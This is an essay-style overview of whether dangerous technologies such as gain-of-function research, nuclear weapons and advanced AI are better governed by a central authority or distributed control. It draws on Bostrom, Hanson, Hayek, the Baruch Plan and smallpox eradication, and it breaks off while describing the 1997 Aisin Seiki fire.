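# Central Hierarchy or Distributed Control: Single Points of Failure in Governing Powerful Technology

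## What the dispute is about

Central hierarchy and distributed control are two ways of arranging the power to permit or forbid a dangerous activity. In a central hierarchy, one body can decide for all the others and overrule them. Under distributed control, many bodies decide and check one another, with none above them all. The choice matters most for technologies that can kill very large numbers of people. Somebody has to be able to stop their misuse, but whoever has that power can also abuse it, make mistakes, or come under the influence of the people they regulate.

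A high-containment laboratory might ask permission to alter a bird-flu virus to find out which mutations would let it spread through the air between mammals. Someone must then decide whether to allow the experiment. If it succeeds, health agencies will know which wild strains to watch, and vaccine makers can start early. But the altered virus could infect a technician who then carries it out of the building, and anyone who reads the published method could repeat the work elsewhere. High-containment laboratories are built to work with dangerous pathogens at biosafety level 3 or 4 (BSL-3 or BSL-4), which makes an escape less likely without ruling it out.

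Governments face similar requests. A United States policy dated 20 July 2026 bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could give a biological agent certain harmful properties, such as easier transmission, with serious consequences for society. The virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and counts the bird-flu experiments of Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka among the work it rules out. Research that only might belong to this class can still get federal money, but it goes through more review. According to Mondaq's legal briefing *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the scientists' own institution reviews it, then the federal government, and an independent third-party body does too.

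Whoever decides whether an experiment can go ahead may wrongly approve a dangerous one or wrongly refuse a safe one. Critics of the American policy have raised both concerns. In Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the reaction, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, warns that the rules could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, sees a policy meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics suspect that the government stopped safe work. The count alone doesn't show whether they are right, because a project that made the bacterium resistant to drugs could be dangerous.

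Of the two errors, a false approval is also easier to detect. It can cause an outbreak, although a dangerous experiment may also pass without incident and look like a good decision afterwards. A false refusal leaves almost no evidence, because nobody can identify the patients whom an unmade vaccine would have saved. An official who is held responsible for accidents but never for lost discoveries therefore has a reason to refuse.

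An official who decides alone and without review is a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail because nothing else can do its work or catch its error. In *A Rubicon*, the security specialist Geer holds that some services must, by definition, contain such a point. His example is the root of the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of addresses, where the only remedy he sees is many layers of defence. He distinguishes this danger from cascade failure, which spreads from one connected part to the next. Replacing the lone official with ten committees does not by itself make anyone safe, because if all ten rely on the same mistaken risk assessment, all ten will approve the same experiment. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several supposedly independent checks fail for one shared reason.

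### The feedback loop and how it breaks

Much of the vocabulary of this dispute comes from cybernetics, the study of how systems steer themselves by measuring results and adjusting what they do. The usual example is a room thermostat that someone sets to 20 degrees. Its sensor measures the air temperature, and the thermostat compares the reading with the setting, switches the heater on if the room is too cold, and measures again. The new reading is feedback, information about the result of an action that returns to the person or device that can change the next action.

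A safety inspectorate runs the same loop with people in it. It aims to keep pathogens from leaving a bird-flu laboratory. Inspectors visit the laboratory, test the air filters, read the incident log and compare what they find with the standard. If something falls short, they order a repair or suspend the licence, then return some weeks later to check whether the repair worked. In *Striving for safety*, Flach, Carroll and colleagues (2015) treat whole organisations as such loops nested inside one another, and they relate safety to the link between what each part can observe and what it can control.

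When the loop works in time, it allows error correction, which means that someone finds a mistake and reverses or contains it before its harm becomes irreversible. For example, the inspectorate might mistakenly approve the experiment in March, discover in May that air flows the wrong way in one room, and halt the work before anyone catches the virus.

The safety engineer Leveson (2012) writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that a controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe, and a model of what it controls. Her accident cases show failures at every step of this control loop.

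Measurement fails when the signal tracks something other than what operators need to know. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators saw a light showing that power was reaching a valve and took it as proof that the valve had moved. An inspectorate that counts completed training forms has the same problem, because staff can complete the forms without being able to handle a spill. Better judgement higher in the hierarchy won't fix this because, according to Leveson, a control system can be no better than its measurements.

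At the next step, comparison, the controller may be wrong about the current situation. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* believed that the car-deck doors were shut when he left the mooring with them open. The standard itself may also be out of date. Standards can take years to write, and a rule that names particular pathogens does not cover one that a laboratory has just made. The American policy replaces an approach based mainly on lists with a broader test of what the research could lead to. Wain-Hobson thinks this is right, since no list can anticipate everything that biology will produce. But even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

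Someone then has to act, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare sort unsafe control actions into four kinds: a needed command is not given, the command given is unsafe, it comes too early or too late, or the controller stops too soon or continues too long. Sometimes the controller has no power over the party it needs to control. An American institution that breaks the new rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, but that penalty does not deter a company that seeks no such funding. Huxiu reports that the government plans to address privately funded research through a new law, which Congress would have to pass.

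A regulator can also have too few ways to respond. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) named the general principle requisite variety, which holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it must counter. If inspectors can only punish a laboratory by closing all of it, they will probably not do so over a torn glove.

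People most easily leave checking again afterwards to somebody else. The United States lost a Milstar satellite because of a typing error on a tape of flight data. The error remained because no group of developers tested with the real tape, each thinking that another group was doing so. The equivalent in the laboratory is a new door seal that the university reports as fitted but nobody tests.

A feedback loop can have every part working and still be too slow. Waterworks in Ontario measure leftover chlorine for a quick hint of contamination and analyse water samples for a more accurate answer later, and they need both. A committee that meets every three months gets only slow feedback, and a respiratory virus can cross a continent between meetings.

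### Three questions that people run together

"Centralised" and "distributed" can each describe several things, and much of the quarrel comes from mixing them up.

The dispute is partly about the level at which people make decisions, whether in the laboratory, at its university, in a ministry, or in an international body. For Leveson, a hierarchy is a set of levels, each of which constrains the one below through anything from detailed orders to a broad target that people below meet in their own way. A hierarchy can therefore still leave many decisions to lower levels. A ministry could write the laboratory's procedures line by line, or it could set a maximum acceptable chance of escape and leave the university to work out the rest. Organizations often move decisions downward to reduce delay, because people on the spot see trouble sooner, but this works only if those above spell out what they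 value and keep checking the results. Investigators of the Milstar loss and of two failed Mars missions all named a poor transition from close oversight to looser supervision as a factor.

Distributed systems also differ in how they combine their members' decisions. If any one of five agencies can license the bird-flu experiment, a laboratory refused by four can apply to the fifth, and the most careless agency sets the standard for everyone. If all five must agree, a dangerous proposal has to get past every one of them, but a single agency that is timid, overworked or friendly with a rival laboratory can block a safe one. People call both systems distributed, but the first leans towards false approval and the second towards false refusal. How far each leans depends on how often the agencies err and whether they err together.

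A central authority that decides alone can wrongly approve an experiment or block a useful one. When several agencies decide, the approval rule determines for which of these mistakes each agency is a single point of failure. If one approval is enough, any agency can cause a false approval on its own. If one refusal is enough to stop an experiment, any agency can block a useful one, but none can cause a false approval alone.

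One experiment can fall under both rules. In the American funding system, potentially dangerous work must pass every layer of review, so one rejection is enough to block the money. But scientists whom the US government turns down can look for another government or a private donor to pay, so worldwide a single approval may be enough.

The remaining question is who can correct the decider. A laboratory that is wrongly refused needs somewhere to appeal, and the neighbours of one that is wrongly approved need someone who can halt the work after it has begun. In Leveson's scheme, legislators make the laws that regulators work under, and accidents, public hearings and official reports carry information back up the hierarchy. In Ontario the provincial government has to set up the water regulators, give them resources, and check that they do their job. This chain of controllers has to end somewhere.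 The top authority is the body where it ends, which no other body in the hierarchy can overrule.

How much a body decides is separate from whether anyone can correct it. A ministry that rules on every application in the country might still answer to a court and an outside auditor, while fifty self-governing laboratories might answer to no one.

### Errors that nobody can undo

With most technologies, people find out what is dangerous by getting it slightly wrong. Ashby worked out when this is possible, using the example of a water bath with a thermostat. When someone puts a cold flask in the bath, the thermostat gets no signal until the water has started to cool. This kind of regulation can never be perfect, because it responds only to errors that have already begun. The better the thermostat holds the temperature steady, the less information it receives. Similarly, an inspectorate that has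 gone twenty years without an escape has very little evidence about which of its precautions prevented one.

Feedback is still useful, because harm often comes in degrees. An animal feels thirsty well before it dies of dehydration, so it has time to drink. Similarly, an inspectorate that hears about small laboratory errors, such as failed alarms and needle pricks, can act before anything worse happens. But with a virus that spreads easily, the first clear signal may be the outbreak. Nor can anyone take back a method once it is published. The extreme case would be mirror life, meaning microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. In theory, these microbes could threaten all life on Earth. The American policy bars federal funding for making them, though scientists still disagree about the ban.

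The alternative to waiting for the error is to anticipate it, as Ashby's mouse does when it runs for its hole as the cat approaches. For the bird-flu experiment, this means forecasting the danger before anyone does the work, with no earlier run of the same experiment as a guide. The initial decision to allow or forbid the work therefore matters far more than it would for a new kind of ladder.

Each camp can point to an irreversible error. People who fear a false approval may cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* summarises it as the claim that technological development under conditions like today's will make the devastation of civilisation likely. People who fear the top authority reply that a body strong enough to stop any laboratory may also be strong enough to prevent its own removal. A false refusal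 can also do irreversible harm if people die in a natural pandemic that the forbidden research would have helped to stop.

### The three positions

Defenders of a strong central authority argue that only a body able to overrule all others can reliably stop the one laboratory that would otherwise go ahead. Defenders of distributed control say that such a body would be the worst single point of failure, and that many independent decision-makers will catch errors it would miss. One version of distributed control is polycentric governance, in which several formally independent decision-making centres take account of one another. Advocates of a moderate hierarchy want higher levels to set limits and settle conflicts, and lower levels to decide the rest. They also want independent bodies to be able to correct every level, including the top.

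The three positions differ partly on questions of fact. A sixth reviewer of the bird-flu experiment might catch what five had missed, or might sign because five had already signed. Courts, auditors and voters might be able to hold a top authority to account, or might depend on that authority for everything they know about its conduct. The positions also differ on values. Someone who thinks one escaped virus could do more harm than a century of vaccines does good will accept many wrongly refused experiments. Much also depends on how often small accidents come before large ones, because all three positions need some way to learn, and only small accidents leave time for it.

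## The case for a strong central authority

If ninety-nine laboratories refuse to do a bird-flu experiment and one does it carelessly, the virus can still reach the towns around the others. Defenders of a strong central authority therefore want a body that can overrule that laboratory and, if necessary, the government that allows the experiment.

The argument predates genetic engineering. EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes a 1945 speech in which Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could continue to exist or must destroy itself. According to Sundaram's *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (2023), Russell's remedy began with a single world government that held a monopoly on military force. He expected that government to be the foundation for equality and individual freedom.

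### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The fullest modern version of this case is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care or wisdom.

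Bostrom's main example, which he calls "easy nukes", imagines that a nuclear bomb could be made with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce, but this was not yet known when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If bombs had been easy to make, Szilard could hardly have warned his colleagues without spreading the secret. A government might have closed every physics department, but the students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery independently. In what Bostrom considers the optimistic version, police would have been confiscating window panes and raiding homes after the first few cities were destroyed.

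Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from a "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. No institution can reliably solve problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely, with many pursuing money, power or comfort and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

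Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. That death toll, as a share of the world's population, would be more than double that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He deliberately sets the threshold below extinction. He reasons that even people who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

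Bostrom classifies black balls by who would cause the damage and why. In his Type-1 vulnerability, "easy nukes", individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. The easier the act, the less destructive it has to be to qualify. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small atomic bomb, but civilisation probably wouldn't last more than a few years if the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release.

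Type-2a covers powerful actors with a reason to use destructive weapons. If submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, neither superpower could have counted on striking back after an attack, so each would have had a motive to fire first. In Type-2b, many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, as drivers would if the climate warmed by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three.

That leaves honest error, which Bostrom calls Type-0. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they happened to be right.

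### Why policing and global governance

Bostrom reaches his remedy by ruling out the alternatives. Stopping all technological development is hardly possible and would itself be a catastrophe, although he does favour slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Making people less destructive would not be enough. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a world of eight billion contains 8,000 of them, and halving the number leaves 4,000. Because nobody knows how few such people a new technology would need, Bostrom guesses that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Secrecy fails when others can rediscover the secret. Governments can control uranium, but they could not control glass if a weapon could be made from it. Punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die.

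That leaves much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance between them. Neither can replace the other. A state with perfect control over its own citizens may still launch a first strike, and a treaty between governments offers no protection against a lone attacker unless each government monitors its own territory. If one person could release a pathogen that kills billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps to protect their privacy, would leave every other state exposed.

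Bostrom illustrates what such policing might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. He says the name's Orwellian ring is intentional. Software flags suspicious activity to officers, who can question the wearer or send a patrol. He calculates that the system would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total.

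Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build a surveillance system after a black ball appears, because such a system takes years to build, while a dangerous method might spread within hours or days of publication. Seeing a danger also does not guarantee agreement about it. Both superpowers knew for decades that nuclear war could annihilate them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament.

Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says it gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. He says almost nothing about those considerations, apart from conceding that a world government could be a single point of failure if a harmful ideology or interest group captured it. He suggests starting with partial measures, such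 as background checks in some laboratories and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order.

His argument also supports only narrow powers. A world authority would need to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and settle conflicts that could devastate civilisation, but it would not need to make states cooperate on much else. Even so, it would offer little protection against honest error. If the world's only decision-maker had accepted a calculation as flawed as the one for Castle Bravo, nobody else could have stopped the test.

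### Doubts about the premise

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is growing more vulnerable. He had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs, hacking and so on let ever smaller groups do ever more harm, as people often say. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years earlier. He also cites Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by an index of lethality and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. The deadliest weapons had become far deadlier over history, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

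These comparisons depend on what one counts. A pilot who deliberately crashes a full airliner acts alone but uses a machine that thousands of people built. A reader of Hanson's post similarly pointed out that someone who steals a nuclear weapon doesn't pay to develop it.

But a black ball could appear without harm rising first. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there. Once the inhabitants learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them might set the whole surface on fire. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example shows why a flat record of past harm is weak evidence about a discovery not yet made. A flat record is better evidence against the claim that the danger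 is already rising, which was Hanson's main target.

Hanson's other complaint is harder to answer. He fears that "bad cases make bad law", and that people cannot sensibly weigh an extreme but unlikely disaster from too little governance against an equally extreme and unlikely one from too much. Bostrom's paper describes disasters from too little governance at length but barely discusses those from too much. Bostrom says the strength of his reason for more governance is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true, but nobody knows that probability.

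Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It is roughly the belief that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even with today's weak policing and governance. Nielsen held this view implicitly for most of his life but now doubts it, and he complains that many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious. He also points out that nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because both concern all the technologies that might ever exist.

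Both hypotheses could be true, because Nielsen's concerns the end of civilisation, whereas Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity. A technology almost certain to kill a fifth of the world's population, but unable to kill everyone, would make both true. So someone who finds extinction far-fetched still has to answer Bostrom. Accepting his hypothesis also doesn't settle what to do about it. Nielsen takes it seriously but is extremely hesitant about universal surveillance, and suspects there are other solutions.

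### The least careful actor

A more modest argument for central authority does not depend on a black ball. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied how individual contributions combine to provide goods that a whole community shares. Under his weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. If each landowner on an island builds the stretch of sea wall along his own land, the wall protects the island only up to the height of its lowest stretch.

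*Global Disease Eradication* (Barrett, 2003) shows that eradicating a disease depends on the country with the lowest vaccination coverage, not on the average. Epidemiologists write R₀ for the number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a share p of the population is immune, that number falls to (1 − p)R₀, and the disease dies out once it drops below one. The critical share is therefore 1 − 1/R₀, or roughly 83 per cent for polio, which has an R₀ of about 6. If 199 countries vaccinate 95 per cent of their people against polio and one country vaccinates 60 per cent, the disease survives there and can return to any country that lets its vaccination coverage fall.

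Barrett argues that governments would sometimes all reach the critical share by themselves. Each may be willing to eliminate the disease if the others do too, in which case they only need to agree on a plan. But as other countries eliminate the disease, the last one imports fewer infections and has less to gain from eliminating its own. Because it counts only the benefit to itself, it may prefer to keep the disease at a tolerable level, even if eradication would be worth far more to the world than it costs. Barrett concludes that eradication will sometimes need strong international institutions that can enforce an agreement.

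But Hirshleifer found that people neglect a shared good less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up. A landowner who skimps on his stretch of wall floods his own land along with everyone else's, so he can't leave the work to his neighbours. The rule alone therefore doesn't establish a need for central authority. That need depends on how the actors differ, such as whether one is too poor to build, cares less about floods, or profits from a low wall.

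Laboratories differ in these ways, though their safety follows the weakest-link rule only approximately, because every laboratory adds some risk. If nine laboratories each have a one in a thousand chance of an escape in a given year, and a tenth has a one in twenty chance, the chance of at least one escape is about 5.9 per cent. An authority that covered only the nine careful laboratories, because only they were willing to join, could do very little to reduce this risk. Even closing all nine would reduce it only to 5 per cent, while bringing the tenth up to their standard would reduce it to about 1 per cent.

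Uniform standards would also stop people from choosing the weakest regulator. The United States requires institutions that handle dangerous pathogens to assess staff with access to those pathogens, but Bostrom notes that, without global coordination, bad actors can seek out places with laxer rules. When more governments or laboratories can go ahead alone, it is more likely that one of them will, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

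Central authority has practical advantages too. Few countries have enough specialists to judge an unusual experiment, and a single body could bring those specialists together and give them access to every incident report. It could also make clear who is responsible for each check, so that no group leaves it to another, as the Milstar developers did.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed a world authority with nearly all these features. The design came from the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely shaped it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In the letter that introduces the report, the committee sees great advantages in an agency that has its own work to do as well as powers of inspection, and finds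 one with "merely police-like powers" much less appealing. This preference makes practical sense because inspectors who have run an enrichment plant know how somebody might misuse one.

The report divided nuclear work into "dangerous" and "nondangerous" activities. The international authority would take over the dangerous ones, leave the rest to individual countries, and revise the division as the technology changed. Time's *Faces to the Sun* explained in 1946 why this would make inspection simpler. If only the authority may enrich uranium, an inspector who finds a national enrichment plant has found a violation and doesn't need to work out whether the owners want electricity or bombs.

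Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* reproduces, called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, starting with the raw material. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), these included all uranium mining, processing, conversion and enrichment. But Baruch warned that safeguards alone could not guarantee that an aggressive nation would not make atomic weapons.

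The veto became one of the main points of dispute over the Baruch Plan. Nuremberg.Media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021), which is sympathetic to the Soviet side, says inspections were to be independent of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and decided by majority vote. Defenders of central authority would see little point in any other arrangement, since no authority can punish a state that can veto its own punishment. But the Soviet government expected to lose the votes. Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) says the majority "clearly belonged to the United States". The Americans also meant to keep their bombs until every part of the plan was working.

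The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram that Gromyko had called for an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July, and a concession on the veto might not have saved it. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

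Bostrom's account of what followed partly supports the case for central authority. The superpowers built about 70,000 warheads between them at the peak, and the world still has no institution that can make them disarm. But nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine states had any when Bostrom wrote. He attributes that small number partly to treaties and other efforts against their spread. Nobody can tell whether the proposed authority would have done better, because it never existed. The failure to create it does show how hard such a body is to found, since the states it would restrain must first agree to it, and in 1946 one of them already had the bomb.

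### Smallpox

The eradication of smallpox is a more encouraging precedent. An office at the World Health Organization (WHO) headquarters in Geneva coordinated the campaign and, according to *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence*, raised unprecedented political and financial support. In December 1979, an independent committee of experts certified that the disease was gone, although some laboratories kept stocks of the virus.

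The head of the campaign, the American physician D. A. Henderson, set a single goal of zero cases instead of the usual counts of vaccinations. He wanted the campaign to have its own money and full-time staff, with links to ordinary health services. He was also willing to go around the hierarchy. *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication* describes one regional office where requests could wait for weeks or months. Henderson sent the supplies directly to the countries that had requested them and forwarded the paperwork to the regional office, as the rules required.

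The most effective method, finding cases and vaccinating the people around them, came from the field. In 1967 the campaign set out to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population in each country. *Smallpox* reports that this succeeded in northern countries but not in the places where the disease was most common, many of which had poor health services. Bill Foege, a missionary doctor in eastern Nigeria, showed that teams did far better when they focused on cases and their contacts, and Henderson adopted and promoted the method. Bhattacharya (2008), in *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*, adds that in South Asia field managers, health workers and local communities all influenced how the campaign went and when it ended.

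The WHO also had little power over its members. Barrett reports that its initial budget for the smallpox eradication programme passed by only two votes, and that over the first seven years all donors together gave less than 200,000 dollars a year in cash. He estimates that the benefits were about 90 times the costs, and in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007) he puts the ratio above 400. Barrett takes the near failure of a programme with such high returns as evidence that international institutions are too weak. Someone who distrusts central power could reply that a weak institution was enough to eradicate smallpox.

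The eradication of smallpox is good evidence for a shared goal, central funding and help for countries that can't manage alone, which Barrett regards as essential to its success. We can learn much less from it about the power to overrule, because poor countries needed vaccine and trained staff, and no government wanted to keep the disease in its population. The WHO never had to show that it could stop a laboratory determined to run a forbidden experiment.

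## The case for distributed control

A body that could stop any laboratory in the world could also stop one that was right. Advocates of distributed control prefer many decision-makers, so that when one makes a mistake, others can carry on without it or repair the damage. They draw on political philosophy, economics and computer security, and favor different arrangements.

### A civilisation without a single goal

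*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann from the Foresight Institute, a research organisation in California, makes the general argument for distributed control. It asks how humanity could survive machines that build things atom by atom and artificial intelligence that outperforms people at every intellectual task. It begins with the claim that civilisation is already more intelligent than any individual, in the sense that it can solve far more of the problems people put to it. Yet civilisation has no overall goal. People, firms and governments make requests of one another, and mostly agree when both sides expect to gain. The paper argues that such voluntary dealings tend, imperfectly, to leave somebody better off and nobody worse off.

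A laboratory and its funder may both gain from a bird-flu experiment while neighbours who never agreed to it carry much of the risk.

Peterson and colleagues think civilisation is safe because its institutions serve so many different ends that none of them can dominate. They object to building one supremely capable system and giving it the right goal, a plan they associate with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before the technology arrived, the designers would have to settle what humans really want, which philosophers have disagreed about for thousands of years. Peterson and colleagues argue that if people know how to restrain one such system, they should use that knowledge to release many at once, under separate control, so that the systems check one another.

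They cite the political philosopher Karl Popper in support. For much of history, they write, philosophers asked who should rule, and philosophers made progress only when they asked whether there had to be a single ruler. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper asked a slightly different question, which was how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. Having no single ruler is one answer, but another is having a ruler whom voters and courts can remove, so Popper's argument supports moderate hierarchy at least as much as distributed control.

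The same is true of the paper's main historical example, the United States Constitution. Its framers aimed to prevent tyranny rather than design the best possible government, and they set the parts of the government against one another. Peterson and colleagues accept that this makes government slower, but they think avoiding the worst outcomes is worth the delay. But the Constitution also created a federal government whose laws override those of the states.

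They also argue that civilisation has already passed a test by surviving corporations and nation states, which are far more capable than any person. That record is less reassuring about small groups, such as Bostrom's five people with a pathogen, who could do great harm without anyone else's help. A state needs the cooperation of thousands of people to do great harm, and some of them may refuse.

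### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument for distributed control in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He held that a central planner is limited more by missing facts than by computing power, because the relevant facts are scattered among people who each know a little about their own time and place. A shipper, for example, knows which steamer is about to leave half empty. An official who turns such details into statistics loses the differences that matter.

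Hayek uses tin to show how people manage without a planner. If a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and users all over the world economise. Few of them know why tin has become scarce, and they don't need to. *Chapter Four, Part II* (2010), from a book on the wisdom of crowds, applies the same idea to problem-solving in general. It argues that independent, self-interested people working separately on a problem will probably find a better solution than anyone directing them from above.

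A laboratory technician may know that a door seal sticks in damp weather, which no official form records. Hayek's argument about local knowledge is a good reason to let the technician stop work without asking the ministry, but a much weaker reason to let the laboratory decide how much risk the town should bear. A shortage of tin raises the price for every user, but no price rises when a laboratory becomes careless, unless an insurer or a court makes the laboratory pay for the danger to other people.

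### Antidotes in the urn

Scattered knowledge also matters to Bostrom's urn argument, because nobody knows in advance which inventions will protect people from others. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can be temporary. In his "easy nukes" example, the danger would end once people had an affordable way to keep the explosions from doing unacceptable damage. Some of his critics conclude that the best protection against black balls is to draw more white ones, meaning beneficial inventions. Strict surveillance of laboratories might prevent bioterrorism, but so might cheap and fast vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger human immune systems.

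These critics add that a central filter would also hold back technologies that protect people. Research on cheaper ways to manufacture vaccines may also make pathogens easier to produce, so a cautious regulator might stop it. A ban can even mainly stop people who intend no harm. Enriching uranium with lasers could make fuel for power stations cheaper, but it could also help someone build a bomb. If an international body forbids it, companies that want to sell electricity will obey, but a government that wants bombs may not.

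Mistakes by a world regulator would also last longer. When one country wrongly forbids a line of research, scientists elsewhere can continue it, and their results may show that the ban was a mistake. Under a worldwide ban, nobody produces those results. This is the false refusal from the bird-flu example on a larger scale, and even harder to detect.

A large number of harmless inventions doesn't show that any of them is an antidote to a particular danger. The critics reason that white balls vastly outnumber black ones, so each black ball will almost certainly have a match. They therefore suppose that a world with every possible invention would be safe, and that only the order of discovery is dangerous. But people have had nuclear weapons for over eighty years and still have no reliable way to protect a city from a large attack.

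Even if every black ball has an antidote, the antidote may come too late. Suppose 100 inventions remain, including one black ball and its only antidote. If people draw one ball at a time in random order, the black ball comes first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two may come out together, which lowers the chance that the black ball comes first to about 45 per cent. They would have to draw 50 at a time to lower it to about 25 per cent. If there are ten black balls, each with its own antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, the chance that every antidote comes before its black ball is 1 in 1,024.

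The critics' case is stronger if disaster doesn't follow a dangerous discovery at once, because faster invention then shortens the dangerous period. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone will use a dangerous method, the chance of disaster is 65 per cent if the antidote takes ten years and 41 per cent if it takes five. But doubling the pace of invention also brings the dangerous method sooner, and it doesn't double the pace at which factories produce vaccines or builders replace houses.

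People may also ignore a defence that already exists. Peterson and colleagues report that computer scientists have known most of the techniques for building largely secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s. The industry meanwhile built a multi-trillion-dollar ecosystem on insecure foundations, and the authors think any protection that costs even 3 per cent more is very unlikely to be widely adopted.

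The point about lasting mistakes still holds if only some dangers have an antidote, because many people could die if a world regulator wrongly blocked even one of those antidotes. But this argument doesn't make the dangers without an antidote any less worrying.

### One defence in place of several

Another objection to a central defence is that people who trust it will neglect other defences. Safety specialists often compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so that the next slice will probably stop a danger that gets through the first. Governments could still add other layers to worldwide surveillance, but they would have less reason to pay for hospital beds, stockpiles of masks or plans for an outbreak if the police seemed able to catch every attacker in time. An attacker who did get through would then do more harm than if governments had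 never trusted the surveillance.

People who have one strong safeguard don't always neglect the others. Cities with strict building codes still pay for fire brigades, but they also have fires every year, which show that the codes aren't enough. People are more tempted to rely on one safeguard when it has never visibly failed. Toyota, for example, bought nearly all of its supply of one brake part from a single company, and a fire at that company's plant in 1997 stopped most of Toyota's production in Japan for several days.

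### The fire at Aisin Seiki

Toyota normally had at least two suppliers for each part. But according to *Toyota Manages Quick Recovery from Fire* (Reitman, 1997), a *Wall Street Journal* report, it had come to buy 99 per cent of its proportioning valves from one company, Aisin Seiki, because Aisin made them well and cheaply. These valves, about the size of a cigarette packet, control the pressure on the rear brakes and help prevent skidding. Toyota later acknowledged that it had not considered the risk of fire.

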